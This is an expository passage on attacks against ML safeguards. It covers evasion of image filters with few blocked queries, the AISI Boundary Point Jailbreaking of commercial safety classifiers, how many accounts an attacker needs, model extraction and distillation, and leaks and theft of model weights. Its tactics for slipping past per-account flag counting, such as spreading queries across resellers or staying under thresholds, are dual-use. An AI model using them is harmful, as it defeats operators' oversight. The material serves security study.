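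An attacker can have fewer uploads blocked if he uses more uploads to find the boundary. Suppose he divides the blend between the beach photograph and the violent picture into 1,000 steps. Bisection finds the boundary in about ten uploads, and the filter blocks about half of them. If he instead starts from the beach and moves one step at a time until the filter blocks him, he may need 1,000 uploads, but only one is blocked. As a compromise, he can move about 32 steps at a time until he is blocked, then go back over the last stretch in single steps. This takes at most about 64 uploads, two of them blocked.

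Debenedetti and colleagues built this method into RayS and tested the original and modified attacks on a commercial detector of indecent images. Both attacks needed to change pixel values by up to 32, which was noticeable but left the content recognisable. The original attack made 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The modified attack made 311, of which it flagged 79. If a site closed each account after seven violations, the original would use up 25 accounts and the modified version 12.

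The method works less well when the attack limits the overall distance between pictures instead of the change to each pixel value. For these attacks, the versions with the fewest blocked queries made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total as the originals. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that this would be worthwhile against a real site. They also saw no easy way to reduce the share of HopSkipJump's test pictures that the filter blocks. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, have since proposed choosing those pictures so that more of them fall on the side of the boundary where the filter allows them, and adjusting the search to how much worse a blocked query is for the attacker than an allowed one.

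An attacker who relies on transfer alone avoids query limits and monitoring until he submits his finished picture. But if he wants to train the surrogate model on the filter's answers, he has to obtain and upload examples of what the filter blocks.

### Tests of deployed safeguard classifiers

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack on two commercial safeguard classifiers. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In both cases the attacker could see only whether the system had flagged each query.

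The attacks also worked on questions the researchers hadn't used to develop them. The researchers scored each answer to a prohibited biology question by the share of required technical details it contained. The average score was 75.6% for GPT-5 and 25.5% for Anthropic's system, though some basic prompting techniques raised the latter to 68%. People had earlier spent about 3,700 hours trying to break a version of Anthropic's system and found only one method that worked on every test question.

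The 660,000 queries cost $330, so the fee for using the model was no real obstacle. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) do not claim that an ordinary customer could have done the same. The accounts in the OpenAI test were exempt from bans. The attack caused a large number of flags, and they say that repeated flags would probably get a standard account closed. The attack also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help.

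UK AISI withheld the code, the attack text and some details of the method because publishing them would help attackers. The Institute is using obscurity to gain time and doesn't count on it as the main defense. It tested the systems in November 2025 and told both companies before publishing, and both have since developed specific countermeasures. Its main advice is to look for suspicious patterns across many queries, since improving a classifier that judges each exchange alone may not stop such attacks.

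### How many accounts an attacker needs

The exemption from bans matters so much that it is worth estimating what the attack would cost without it. Let $Q$ be the number of queries, $r$ the share that the classifier flags, and $T$ the number of flags after which the company closes an account. The attacker needs

$$N = \frac{rQ}{T}$$

accounts, provided that he can carry his progress from one to the next. Suppose that the classifier flags a third of 660,000 queries and an account closes after ten flags. Then

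$$N = \frac{220{,}000}{10} = 22{,}000$$

If an account costs $1, the attack costs about $22,000 instead of $330. Each account lasts for only about 30 queries, so a limit of 1,000 queries a day would make no difference to this attacker.

The company could close accounts sooner, but honest users also get flagged by mistake. The next table assumes that an honest user sends 1,000 queries during the period in which the company counts flags and that false alarms occur independently. The last two columns give the chance that the company wrongly closes this user's account at two different false-alarm rates per query.

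| Flags before closure | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $20 each | Wrongly closed, 0.1% false alarms | Wrongly closed, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220,000 | $220,000 | $4.4 million | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 73,334 | $73,000 | $1.5 million | 8% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 22,000 | $22,000 | $440,000 | Under 0.0001% | 54% |
| 30 | 7,334 | $7,300 | $147,000 | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.0001% |

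If the classifier's false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the company can close accounts after ten flags and almost never lose an honest customer. At 1%, the same rule would close the accounts of more than half of its honest users. To avoid this, the company would have to allow about 30 flags, which cuts the attacker's costs by two thirds. A more accurate classifier therefore helps enforce bans, even if a determined attacker can still get past it.

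False alarms are not really independent. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of a virologist's questions, she collects about 50 flags in 1,000 queries and loses her account under any rule in the table. The company could review such accounts by hand or approve some users in advance.

The attacker can also reduce the number of accounts he needs. If he finds a version of the attack for which the classifier flags only 5% of queries, he needs 3,300 accounts at ten flags each. If old flags expire after a month, he can keep 1,000 accounts open indefinitely by stopping at nine flags each. At 9,000 flags a month, he reaches 220,000 in about two years. By then the company will probably have changed the classifier, so such a rule protects best when the operator updates the model often.

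### Identity checks and shared accounts

The price of an account varies more than any other number in this calculation. Chen and colleagues assumed that opening one requires something like a valid credit card, a phone number or a fee. Feng and colleagues assumed that fake accounts cost next to nothing and therefore considered the 2019 detector trivially broken. Raff and colleagues advise requiring a credit card at sign-up, which raises the price, but an attacker can buy accounts that other people have opened.

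An operator can hinder the attacker more by checking identity documents and allowing each person one account. The attacker in the example then needs 22,000 people, or their documents, and any of them might lead an investigator to him. Like a public query limit, this rule satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the checks are hard to fool. Honest users give up some privacy, and people without suitable documents lose access.

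Shared accounts make it harder to catch an attacker by counting flags. Suppose a reseller buys access to the model and offers it to 5,000 customers, each of whom sends 1,000 queries. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, honest customers alone cause about 5,000 flags, so the operator can't close the reseller's account after ten flags and has to watch the rate of flags instead. An attacker who sent all his queries through this reseller would add 220,000 flags and be easy to notice. If he spread the queries over 1,000 similar resellers, he would add only 220 flags to each, a rise of about 4% that could pass for ordinary variation.

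The operator can require resellers to attach a separate identifier to each customer's queries and apply the ten-flag rule to each customer. The operator then depends on the resellers to check that two identifiers don't belong to the same person. The same difficulty arises when someone tries to copy a model through many accounts.

The operator can also restrict his most capable model to customers he has vetted. If 500 organisations have one account each, an attacker can't open new accounts and has to take over existing ones. Even if he took over all 500, a limit of ten flags per account would allow the attacker only 5,000 flags, about 2% of what the attack in the example needs. But many people share a large organisation's account, so the operator will probably have to allow it more than ten flags or get the organisation to identify its individual users.

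## Whether a hidden model can be copied through its answers

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or training a working copy, from its answers. Account rules protect a hidden model from extraction only if it takes more queries than the rules allow. An attacker who has a copy can compute gradients on his own machine, where the operator can't count or compare his queries.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measures how many queries an attacker can save by copying a model first. An attacker who reconstructs people's faces from a face recognition model through queries alone needs about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for the 40 people in the training data. If he copies the model first, he needs only 41,216 queries for all 40. The arithmetic is similar for the image filter. If copying the filter takes 10,000 uploads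 and attacking it directly takes 1,000 per picture, then copying takes fewer uploads for anyone with more than ten pictures to get through, as long as attacks on the copy also work on the filter.

### What counts as a copy

An exact copy of a model would have the same architecture and weights, but nobody can be sure of getting one from answers alone, because different weights can produce identical answers. A neural network is made of neurons, small units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it doesn't change the network's answers. When researchers say they have recovered a network's weights, they mean that any remaining differences from the original are of this harmless kind. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*,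 call such a copy functionally equivalent, meaning that it gives the same output as the original for every possible input.

They also describe two looser kinds of copy. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on most inputs of some specified kind, even where the original is wrong. A high-accuracy copy is as good at the task as the original but may make different mistakes. Suppose the image filter wrongly allows violent pictures taken in dim light. A competitor who wants to sell his own filter would prefer a copy that blocks them, but someone trying to get violent pictures past the original needs a copy that allows them too.

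So an evasion attacker wants a copy with high fidelity, especially on altered pictures close to the filter's boundary. Jagielski and colleagues note that more adversarial examples transfer when the copy is faithful. But the attacker can succeed with much less than functional equivalence. The surrogate for MetaMind's digit classifier misread many ordinary digits, yet most of the digits altered with its help fooled the original.

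### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta)}}$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta$$

The attacker chose the features, so the only unknowns are the $d$ weights and the constant. Each query gives one linear equation, so $d+1$ suitably different queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns.

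Take a spam filter with $d=2$, where $x_1$ is the number of links in an email and $x_2$ the number of words in capitals. The attacker submits three emails:

| Links | Words in capitals | Probability of spam | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3100 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

The first row gives $\beta=-2.0$. Adding a link raises the sum by 1.2, so $w_1=1.2$, and adding a word in capitals raises it by 0.5, so $w_2=0.5$. If the filter blocks everything above a probability of 0.5, it blocks an email when $1.2x_1+0.5x_2$ exceeds 2. The attacker can work out, without sending another email, that a message with one link will get through with one word in capitals but not with two.

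Rounding the probabilities hardly helps the operator. If they were rounded to two decimal places, the attacker would calculate weights of 1.19 and 0.48 and a constant of −1.99, which are close enough to reach the same conclusion.

Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several public datasets by querying them. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's platform, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. They also copied models that they had trained on Amazon's and BigML's services. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on years of records can take as few queries to copy as one trained on a small dataset.

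A small neural network was harder to copy because its equations are not linear. One with 20 hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) had 2,225 unknown numbers. Using 11,125 queries, the researchers built a copy that matched the original on 99.96% of test inputs. When the services returned only labels, the researchers' best attacks produced copies that matched on more than 99% of inputs for many kinds of model, but took up to 100 times as many queries.

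### Recovering larger networks from their creases

ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, reveal much more precise information. Each hidden neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A plot of the network's output is a surface made of flat pieces that meet in creases, with a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off.

Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

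$$f(x_1,x_2)=2\max(0,\;3x_1+x_2-6)$$

The attacker holds $x_2$ at 0 and raises $x_1$. The output stays at 0 until $x_1=2$ and then starts to rise, so there is a crease at the point $(2,0)$. He then measures how sharply the slope changes there, stepping a small distance $\epsilon$ to either side in some direction $e$:

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon e)+f(x-\epsilon e)-2f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, this gives $(0.6+0-0)/0.1=6$ in the direction of $x_1$ and $(0.2+0-0)/0.1=2$ in the direction of $x_2$, so the neuron's two weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. Its sum must be zero at the crease, so on that scale its constant is −6. In a bigger network, other neurons also add slope, but their contributions cancel in this formula unless one of them switches at the same place.

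The formula gives the same result whichever side of the crease the neuron is active on, so the attacker has to work out the side separately. Once he has done this for every neuron in the first layer, he can calculate that layer's output and attack the second layer as if it were the first.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a network with 4,020 weights and constants using about 370,000 queries, and a digit classifier with 100,480 using about 3 million. The second attack took less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. It used roughly 30 queries per number recovered. At that rate, an image classifier with 25 million weights would take about 750 million queries, if the attack worked on it at all.

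They treat extraction as codebreaking, with the weights as the key. Ciphers have to withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs, and cryptographers took decades to learn how to design them. Developers of neural networks design for accuracy and usually don't consider such an attacker. They argue that it would be surprising if the resulting models happened to resist one. Encrypting the computation so that the user never handles the model doesn't prevent extraction, because the user still receives the answers.

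In deeper networks, the difficult step was finding the active side of each neuron. The 2020 attack could take exponentially long, and each additional neuron might double the work. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a method that does this step in polynomial time and applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights and constants.

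These attacks assumed the attacker knew the number of layers in the network and the number of neurons in each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered the architecture along with the weights. Their method guesses a layer's width, starting from 1, and runs part of the extraction. If the guess is too high by three, for instance, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. Keeping the architecture secret therefore adds little protection where the attacker can see raw outputs.

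The remaining assumptions are much harder to meet. The 2020 attack needs the network's raw output, before any conversion to probabilities, calculated to about 16 significant digits. The attacker also has to submit inputs precise enough to land on a crease. The image filter accepts picture files, which usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and returns a score with a few decimal places. Nobody has shown that these methods work under such conditions, or on anything near the size of a modern commercial model.

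### Recovering weights from labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but he can trace the boundary between two classes. In a ReLU network this boundary is also made of flat pieces, and it bends where it meets a crease. He can learn something about one neuron from each bend.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first such attack and reported extracting a network with 100,000 weights in several hours on one processor core. The network had that many weights because its input was large, but it had at most four hidden neurons. The method tried every combination of active sides, which is feasible for four neurons but not for hundreds.

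A month later, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues claimed to have extracted 935,370 weights and constants from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, 2024). To find a neuron's active side, they follow the boundary away from a bend in both directions and check which way another neuron switches sooner.

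Two later papers qualify this result. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) points out that some neurons are active for almost every input. To recover such a neuron, the attacker has to find an input that switches it off, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks, and failing to recover even one neuron may stop the attack. The paper proposes a way around this that uses the next layer. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) notes that the 2024 experiments on trained networks looked inside the network to find each neuron's active side, so they didn't show that an outsider could complete the attack.

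The 2026 paper describes its attack as probably the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. The method finds each neuron's active side by comparing the directions of the boundary on either side of each bend. The attacker has already measured these directions, so this step usually takes no further queries. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method found the right side for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for the 2024 method when both used 50 bends per neuron. That test used error-free results for the earlier steps of the attack.

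The networks that Ito and colleagues extracted from start to finish were much smaller, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Random inputs look like noise, so the agreement on real pictures could be higher or lower. The published attacks still cannot exactly extract a filter of practical size that returns only labels.

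### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker who doesn't need the exact weights can submit a collection of pictures to the hidden model and train his own model on the labels it returns. This works with any architecture and with ordinary pictures.

Jagielski and colleagues tested this kind of copying on an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker submitted ImageNet training pictures to the classifier and trained a new model on its answers. For comparison, the researchers trained the same architecture on ImageNet's public labels. The table shows how often the correct class was among each model's five best guesses. The hidden model achieved 97.2%.

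| Source of the labels | 130,000 pictures | 1.3 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 83.50% | 93.70% |
| All of the hidden model's scores | 84.81% | 94.26% |
| Its five highest scores | 85.00% | 94.21% |

Hiding all but five of the 1,000 scores made no real difference. Copying the model gave the attacker only a small advantage over training on the free public labels, and the copy remained about three percentage points behind the original. Copying helps much more when no public labels exist. Google once charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, and at that price labels for all 1.3 million pictures would cost about $1,950, far less than paying people to label them.

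An attacker with plenty of unlabelled pictures may need very few queries. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the CIFAR-10 training pictures without their labels and a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures. The attacker's copy was 87.98% accurate after 250 queries and 93.29% accurate after 4,000, compared with 95.75% for the original. One account on our image-sharing service could make 4,000 queries in four days.

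Fidelity is harder to achieve this way. On pictures of clothing, copies trained on an original's answers gave the same label as the original for about 93% of ordinary test pictures. On pictures altered to fool the original, agreement fell to about 67%. Reusing the original's starting weights and order of training examples raised it only to about 74%. These are not success rates for a transfer attack, in which the attacker alters pictures to fool the copy and then tries them on the original. They show that a copy can seem nearly perfect on ordinary pictures and still differ from the original on many of the altered pictures that matter for evasion.

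Some networks cannot be copied efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks that return zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs, which an attacker can only find by luck. With ten relevant pixels and 256 possible values per pixel, finding one could take about $10^{24}$ queries. An operator could hide an odd behaviour in a filter this way, but this would not stop anyone from copying how the filter treats ordinary pictures.

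### The Proofpoint email filter

In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied part of Proofpoint's commercial spam filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers (lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide) of the emails it processed. Pearce and Landers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. Proofpoint had probably never thought of the headers as an interface that returned scores.

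According to the case file in MITRE's public list of attacks, the attackers chose one score that measured how safe the system rated a message, on a scale of roughly 1 to 999, and trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in the email. They then searched this copy for words that raised or lowered the score. "Calculation" and "asset" made an email look safer, while "software" and "unsub" made it look worse. They used such words to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

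The researchers learned from the copy which words to use, even though it covered only one of the system's scores and didn't have to resemble Proofpoint's model internally. A list of such words also works for other people's emails, so one person's copy can help many spammers. Keeping the weights secret did nothing to prevent this. Removing the scores before emails left the servers of Proofpoint's customers would have slowed the attack considerably, because an attacker would then have learned only whether each message got through.

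### What a language model's scores reveal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its last hidden layer produces a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the layer's width. The model multiplies this list by a table of weights $W$, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary, to get a score for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024.

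The scores therefore can't vary freely. Take a tiny model with four tokens and a width of 2:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the last hidden layer produces $(1,2)$ for one prompt and $(3,1)$ for another, the scores are $(1,2,3,0)$ and $(3,1,4,5)$. For a third prompt, it produces $(2,-1)$ and the scores are $(2,-1,1,5)$, which is the second list minus the first. Every other list of scores will also be a linear combination of the first two. An attacker who sees this pattern knows that the hidden layer's width is 2 without seeing $W$ or the hidden layer.

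For a real model, the attacker collects score lists for more prompts than the likely width and computes their rank, which is the number of lists left after discarding every list that is a combination of earlier ones. Because of rounding errors, later lists are never perfect combinations of earlier ones, but the mismatch drops sharply once the attacker has enough lists, and the number of lists at which it drops reveals the width.

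Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's API returned probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. By adding the same large bias to a reference token and four others, a customer could push all five into the returned list and compare their original scores. Reading the scores of 50,000 tokens for one prompt would take about 12,500 such requests. Finding the width requires the scores of only slightly more tokens per prompt than the width itself, so it might take around 300,000 short requests for a model with $h=1{,}024$.

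For less than $20, the attack recovered the whole final table $W$ of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. It recovered $W$ only up to an unknown mixing of its columns, because a different $W$ with a correspondingly different hidden layer gives the same scores. The researchers also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's width but did not publish it, and they estimated that recovering the model's final table would cost less than $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

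Neither attack recovered the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation. An attacker with only the final table can't run the model or compute a gradient from the prompt to the answer, so the table gives little direct help in getting past the model's restrictions. The discovery mattered more as proof that a commercial API was leaking exact weights. Finlayson and colleagues also saw a benefit for customers. Each model's scores occupy a characteristic space, so customers could use them to check whether a provider had quietly replaced one model with another.

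OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI still let a customer's bias affect which token the model chose, but the bias no longer changed the probabilities that the API returned. This blocked the faster way of reading scores outside the top few. The researchers also described a slower method that needs no probabilities: the attacker adjusts the bias until the chosen token changes, much as a label-only attacker looks for the boundary between two classes. The operator can prevent this too by withdrawing the bias option, but honest customers would also lose it.

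### Distillation of commercial language models

Companies with large language models now worry more about others copying their models' abilities than about them copying the exact weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model to produce answers similar to those collected from a stronger model. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

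OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, and repeated the accusation to a US congressional committee in February 2026. That month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get its Gemini model to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic (2026) made the most detailed claims, in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

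All of these figures come from the companies themselves, based on internal logs and inferences about who was behind the accounts. The companies also have a commercial interest in presenting rivals' progress as copying. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rival models improved.

If Anthropic's totals are right, each account sent fewer than 700 queries on average. A limit of 1,000 a day would have been no obstacle, and many of the accounts would have looked like ordinary customers individually. The operator would have to notice that thousands of accounts were asking for similar material, which again requires linking accounts. Raff and colleagues suggest checking whether customers' use fits what the company knows about them. For instance, a translation service customer who appears to live in France but translates between many pairs of languages that don't include French deserves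 a closer look.

Operators can also make each answer less useful for copying the model. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to protect its competitive advantage. This gives rivals less step-by-step reasoning to train their own models on, but it also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached its answer.

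*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on model extraction and its prevention. It finds that attackers can fool many of the defenses and that others work only under specific conditions. Some methods detect copying while it happens or afterward but don't prevent it. Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to hide the influence of individual training examples, but they say it only slows model extraction.

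### Copying or building

Raff and colleagues doubt that many people have a reason to copy a model. Copying takes time and money, the result is usually no better than the original, and the copier stays behind as the owner keeps improving the model. They note that open-source developers reproduced much of the capability of OpenAI's GPT model, which Microsoft had licensed exclusively, and released the result free. They also discuss researchers who copied a translation service for one pair of languages. Such services cover more than 100 languages, so copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times, and it would be easier to build a translation system.

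The ImageNet results support this objection where good public data exists, since free labels were almost as useful as the hidden model's answers. The objection is less convincing for translation, because a company that wants to offer one language pair needs only one copy, and one willing to translate everything through English needs about 100 rather than 5,000.

An answer from a large language model may be worth far more than the label on a photograph. If an expert charges $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to write a worked solution, sixteen million solutions would cost $160 million. If a model writes each one in 1,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, they would cost $240,000. Some of the answers will be wrong or useless, and a rival still has to train a capable model to learn from them. But the rival can use the copied answers alongside its own data. If the laboratories' accusations are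 true, several companies have judged this worthwhile.

Someone who copies a filter in order to evade it doesn't need a copy good enough to sell. If the filter learned from public data, he may not need to copy it at all, since attacks built on independently trained models often work against undefended classifiers. In that case Raff and colleagues are right that building a model is easier than copying one, but this doesn't protect the operator. A separate model may not reveal the particular mistakes of a filter that learned from private data, and the filter's answers then become the attacker's best source of information about them.

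Those answers can be expensive to collect if the service penalizes users for blocked uploads. Suppose an attacker needs 4,000 labelled pictures to train a useful copy, and the filter blocks half of them. If the service closes an account after ten blocked uploads, he needs 200 accounts. He can afford them at $1 each, but not if every account requires a different person's identity documents.

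## Whether weights and designs stay secret

An attacker who can't afford enough accounts to copy a filter may be able to get the original instead. Its weights and design are stored in files, which can leak through a product that users take apart, a badly configured server, a recipient who passes them on, or an employee.

### Products that users can take apart

Cylance sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to detect malicious files. The network ran on customers' machines, so the company encrypted it and made the surrounding code hard to read. In 2019 two researchers from the security firm Skylight Cyber bought a copy and reverse-engineered it. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the encryption was little help because the program contained the key. The researchers began testing files without the key, using a small program that passed the encrypted model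 to Cylance's own scoring function.

The model converted each file into 7,000 numbers, many of which depended on the strings (pieces of text) in the file. A separate list named families of programs that Cylance treated as exceptions, including the online game Rocket League. The researchers guessed that text from this game might also lead the model to rate a file as less malicious. They extracted about 5 MB of it and added it to the end of Mimikatz, a hacking tool. Mimikatz's score rose from −852 to 999 on Cylance's scale, which runs from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless. They then cut the addition to 60 KB by comparing the game's text with the strings the model checked for.

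Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that about 84% of the malicious files the researchers tested got past the program this way. In Cylance's own tests, 50% did. The researchers had white-box access but never computed a gradient, so anyone who looks only for gradient attacks would miss the damage from a leak like this.

The attack became public on 18 July 2019, and Cylance issued a patch three days later. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the trick but recorded no case of them doing so.

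Apple's NeuralHash also reached users' devices. This neural network converts a picture into a hash, a string of 96 bits that should stay the same if someone resizes or crops the picture. In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would hash photographs being uploaded to iCloud and compare the hashes with a database of known child sexual abuse images. The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021) says that the model appeared to have been on iPhones since at least 14 December 2020. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* says that it was among the operating system's hidden APIs.

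On 18 August 2021 a user called AsuharietYgvar published details of the extracted model. Cox and colleagues (2021), quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*, reported that within hours someone else claimed to have found two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version. The model had been on phones for eight months, but few people had a reason to look for it before the announcement, so those months don't measure how long it took to extract. Someone published it about two weeks after the announcement.

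Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and attacked it using its gradients. With the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs standing in for Apple's database, they altered 90.81% of 10,000 other pictures so that each matched one of these hashes. Someone could use such pictures to get an innocent person flagged. The researchers could also alter a picture so that it no longer matched its original hash, which would let an illegal picture go undetected. Apple had not yet launched the system, so they tested the attacks on the model and not on a running service.

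Apple hadn't planned to rely on keeping NeuralHash secret. In *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021), Apple explained that researchers would be able to inspect the code on their devices. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple's servers would check the pictures with a second, independent hash, and employees would then look at them. The blog Educated Guesswork pointed out in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* that the second hash had to stay secret for this to work, and that Apple could change it if it leaked. Apple's plan therefore resembled the middle position. But the server's check was only meant to catch false matches, so it would not catch an illegal picture that someone had altered to make NeuralHash miss it.

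### Servers, recipients and employees

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still expose it by mistake. Raff and colleagues describe a case, reported in the press in 2020, in which anyone could obtain a facial recognition service's training data and code. They don't list the weights among the exposed material, but an attacker with the data and code could have trained a close surrogate. They group it with cases in which an outsider told the company about a weakness and no malicious use is confirmed. They suggest keeping the original data off the network and working with a marked copy, so the company can recognise stolen data if it turns up elsewhere.

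Sharing weights with outsiders also risks a leak. Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA in early 2023, and a recipient passed them on. The leak was in the news by 8 March. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites it as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. The report counts a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024, as arguably another. The LLaMA leak ended Meta's control over who could run the model, but it did not help anyone get past a hosted filter.

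The best documented insider case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) cites court records showing that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. He uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service and downloaded them to his computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. The pages described Google's chips, its networking equipment and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models.

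A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August a judge threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

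Ding wanted the material to build a business, not to attack a model. He founded a company in China to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's computing platform from one of the company's documents: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". None of the reported trade secrets would help someone evade an image filter.

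The verdict confirmed the theft in 2026, but the files had left Google by spring 2023. If thefts committed in 2025 and 2026 take as long to reach a verdict, courts will confirm them between late 2027 and 2029. The AI companies' accusations of distillation have weaker support, and they concern copied answers, not stolen weights.

### Routes of theft and levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups:

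- running unauthorized code on the company's machines
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around it, for example through a misconfigured server or a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, including model extraction and distillation
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no outside connection
- entering the building or tampering with equipment
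- compromising suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Strong protection against one group does little against another. A company can encrypt its weights perfectly and still lose them to an engineer who takes a bribe. RAND therefore proposed five security levels, each including all the measures of the level below. The table lists the attackers each level should usually stop and some of the measures it adds.

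| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Passwords plus a second proof of identity; a log of who had access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult |
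| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production; eight independent layers |

An employee like Ding falls under level 3. RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company that has only reached level 2. In 2024 it thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from government security agencies.

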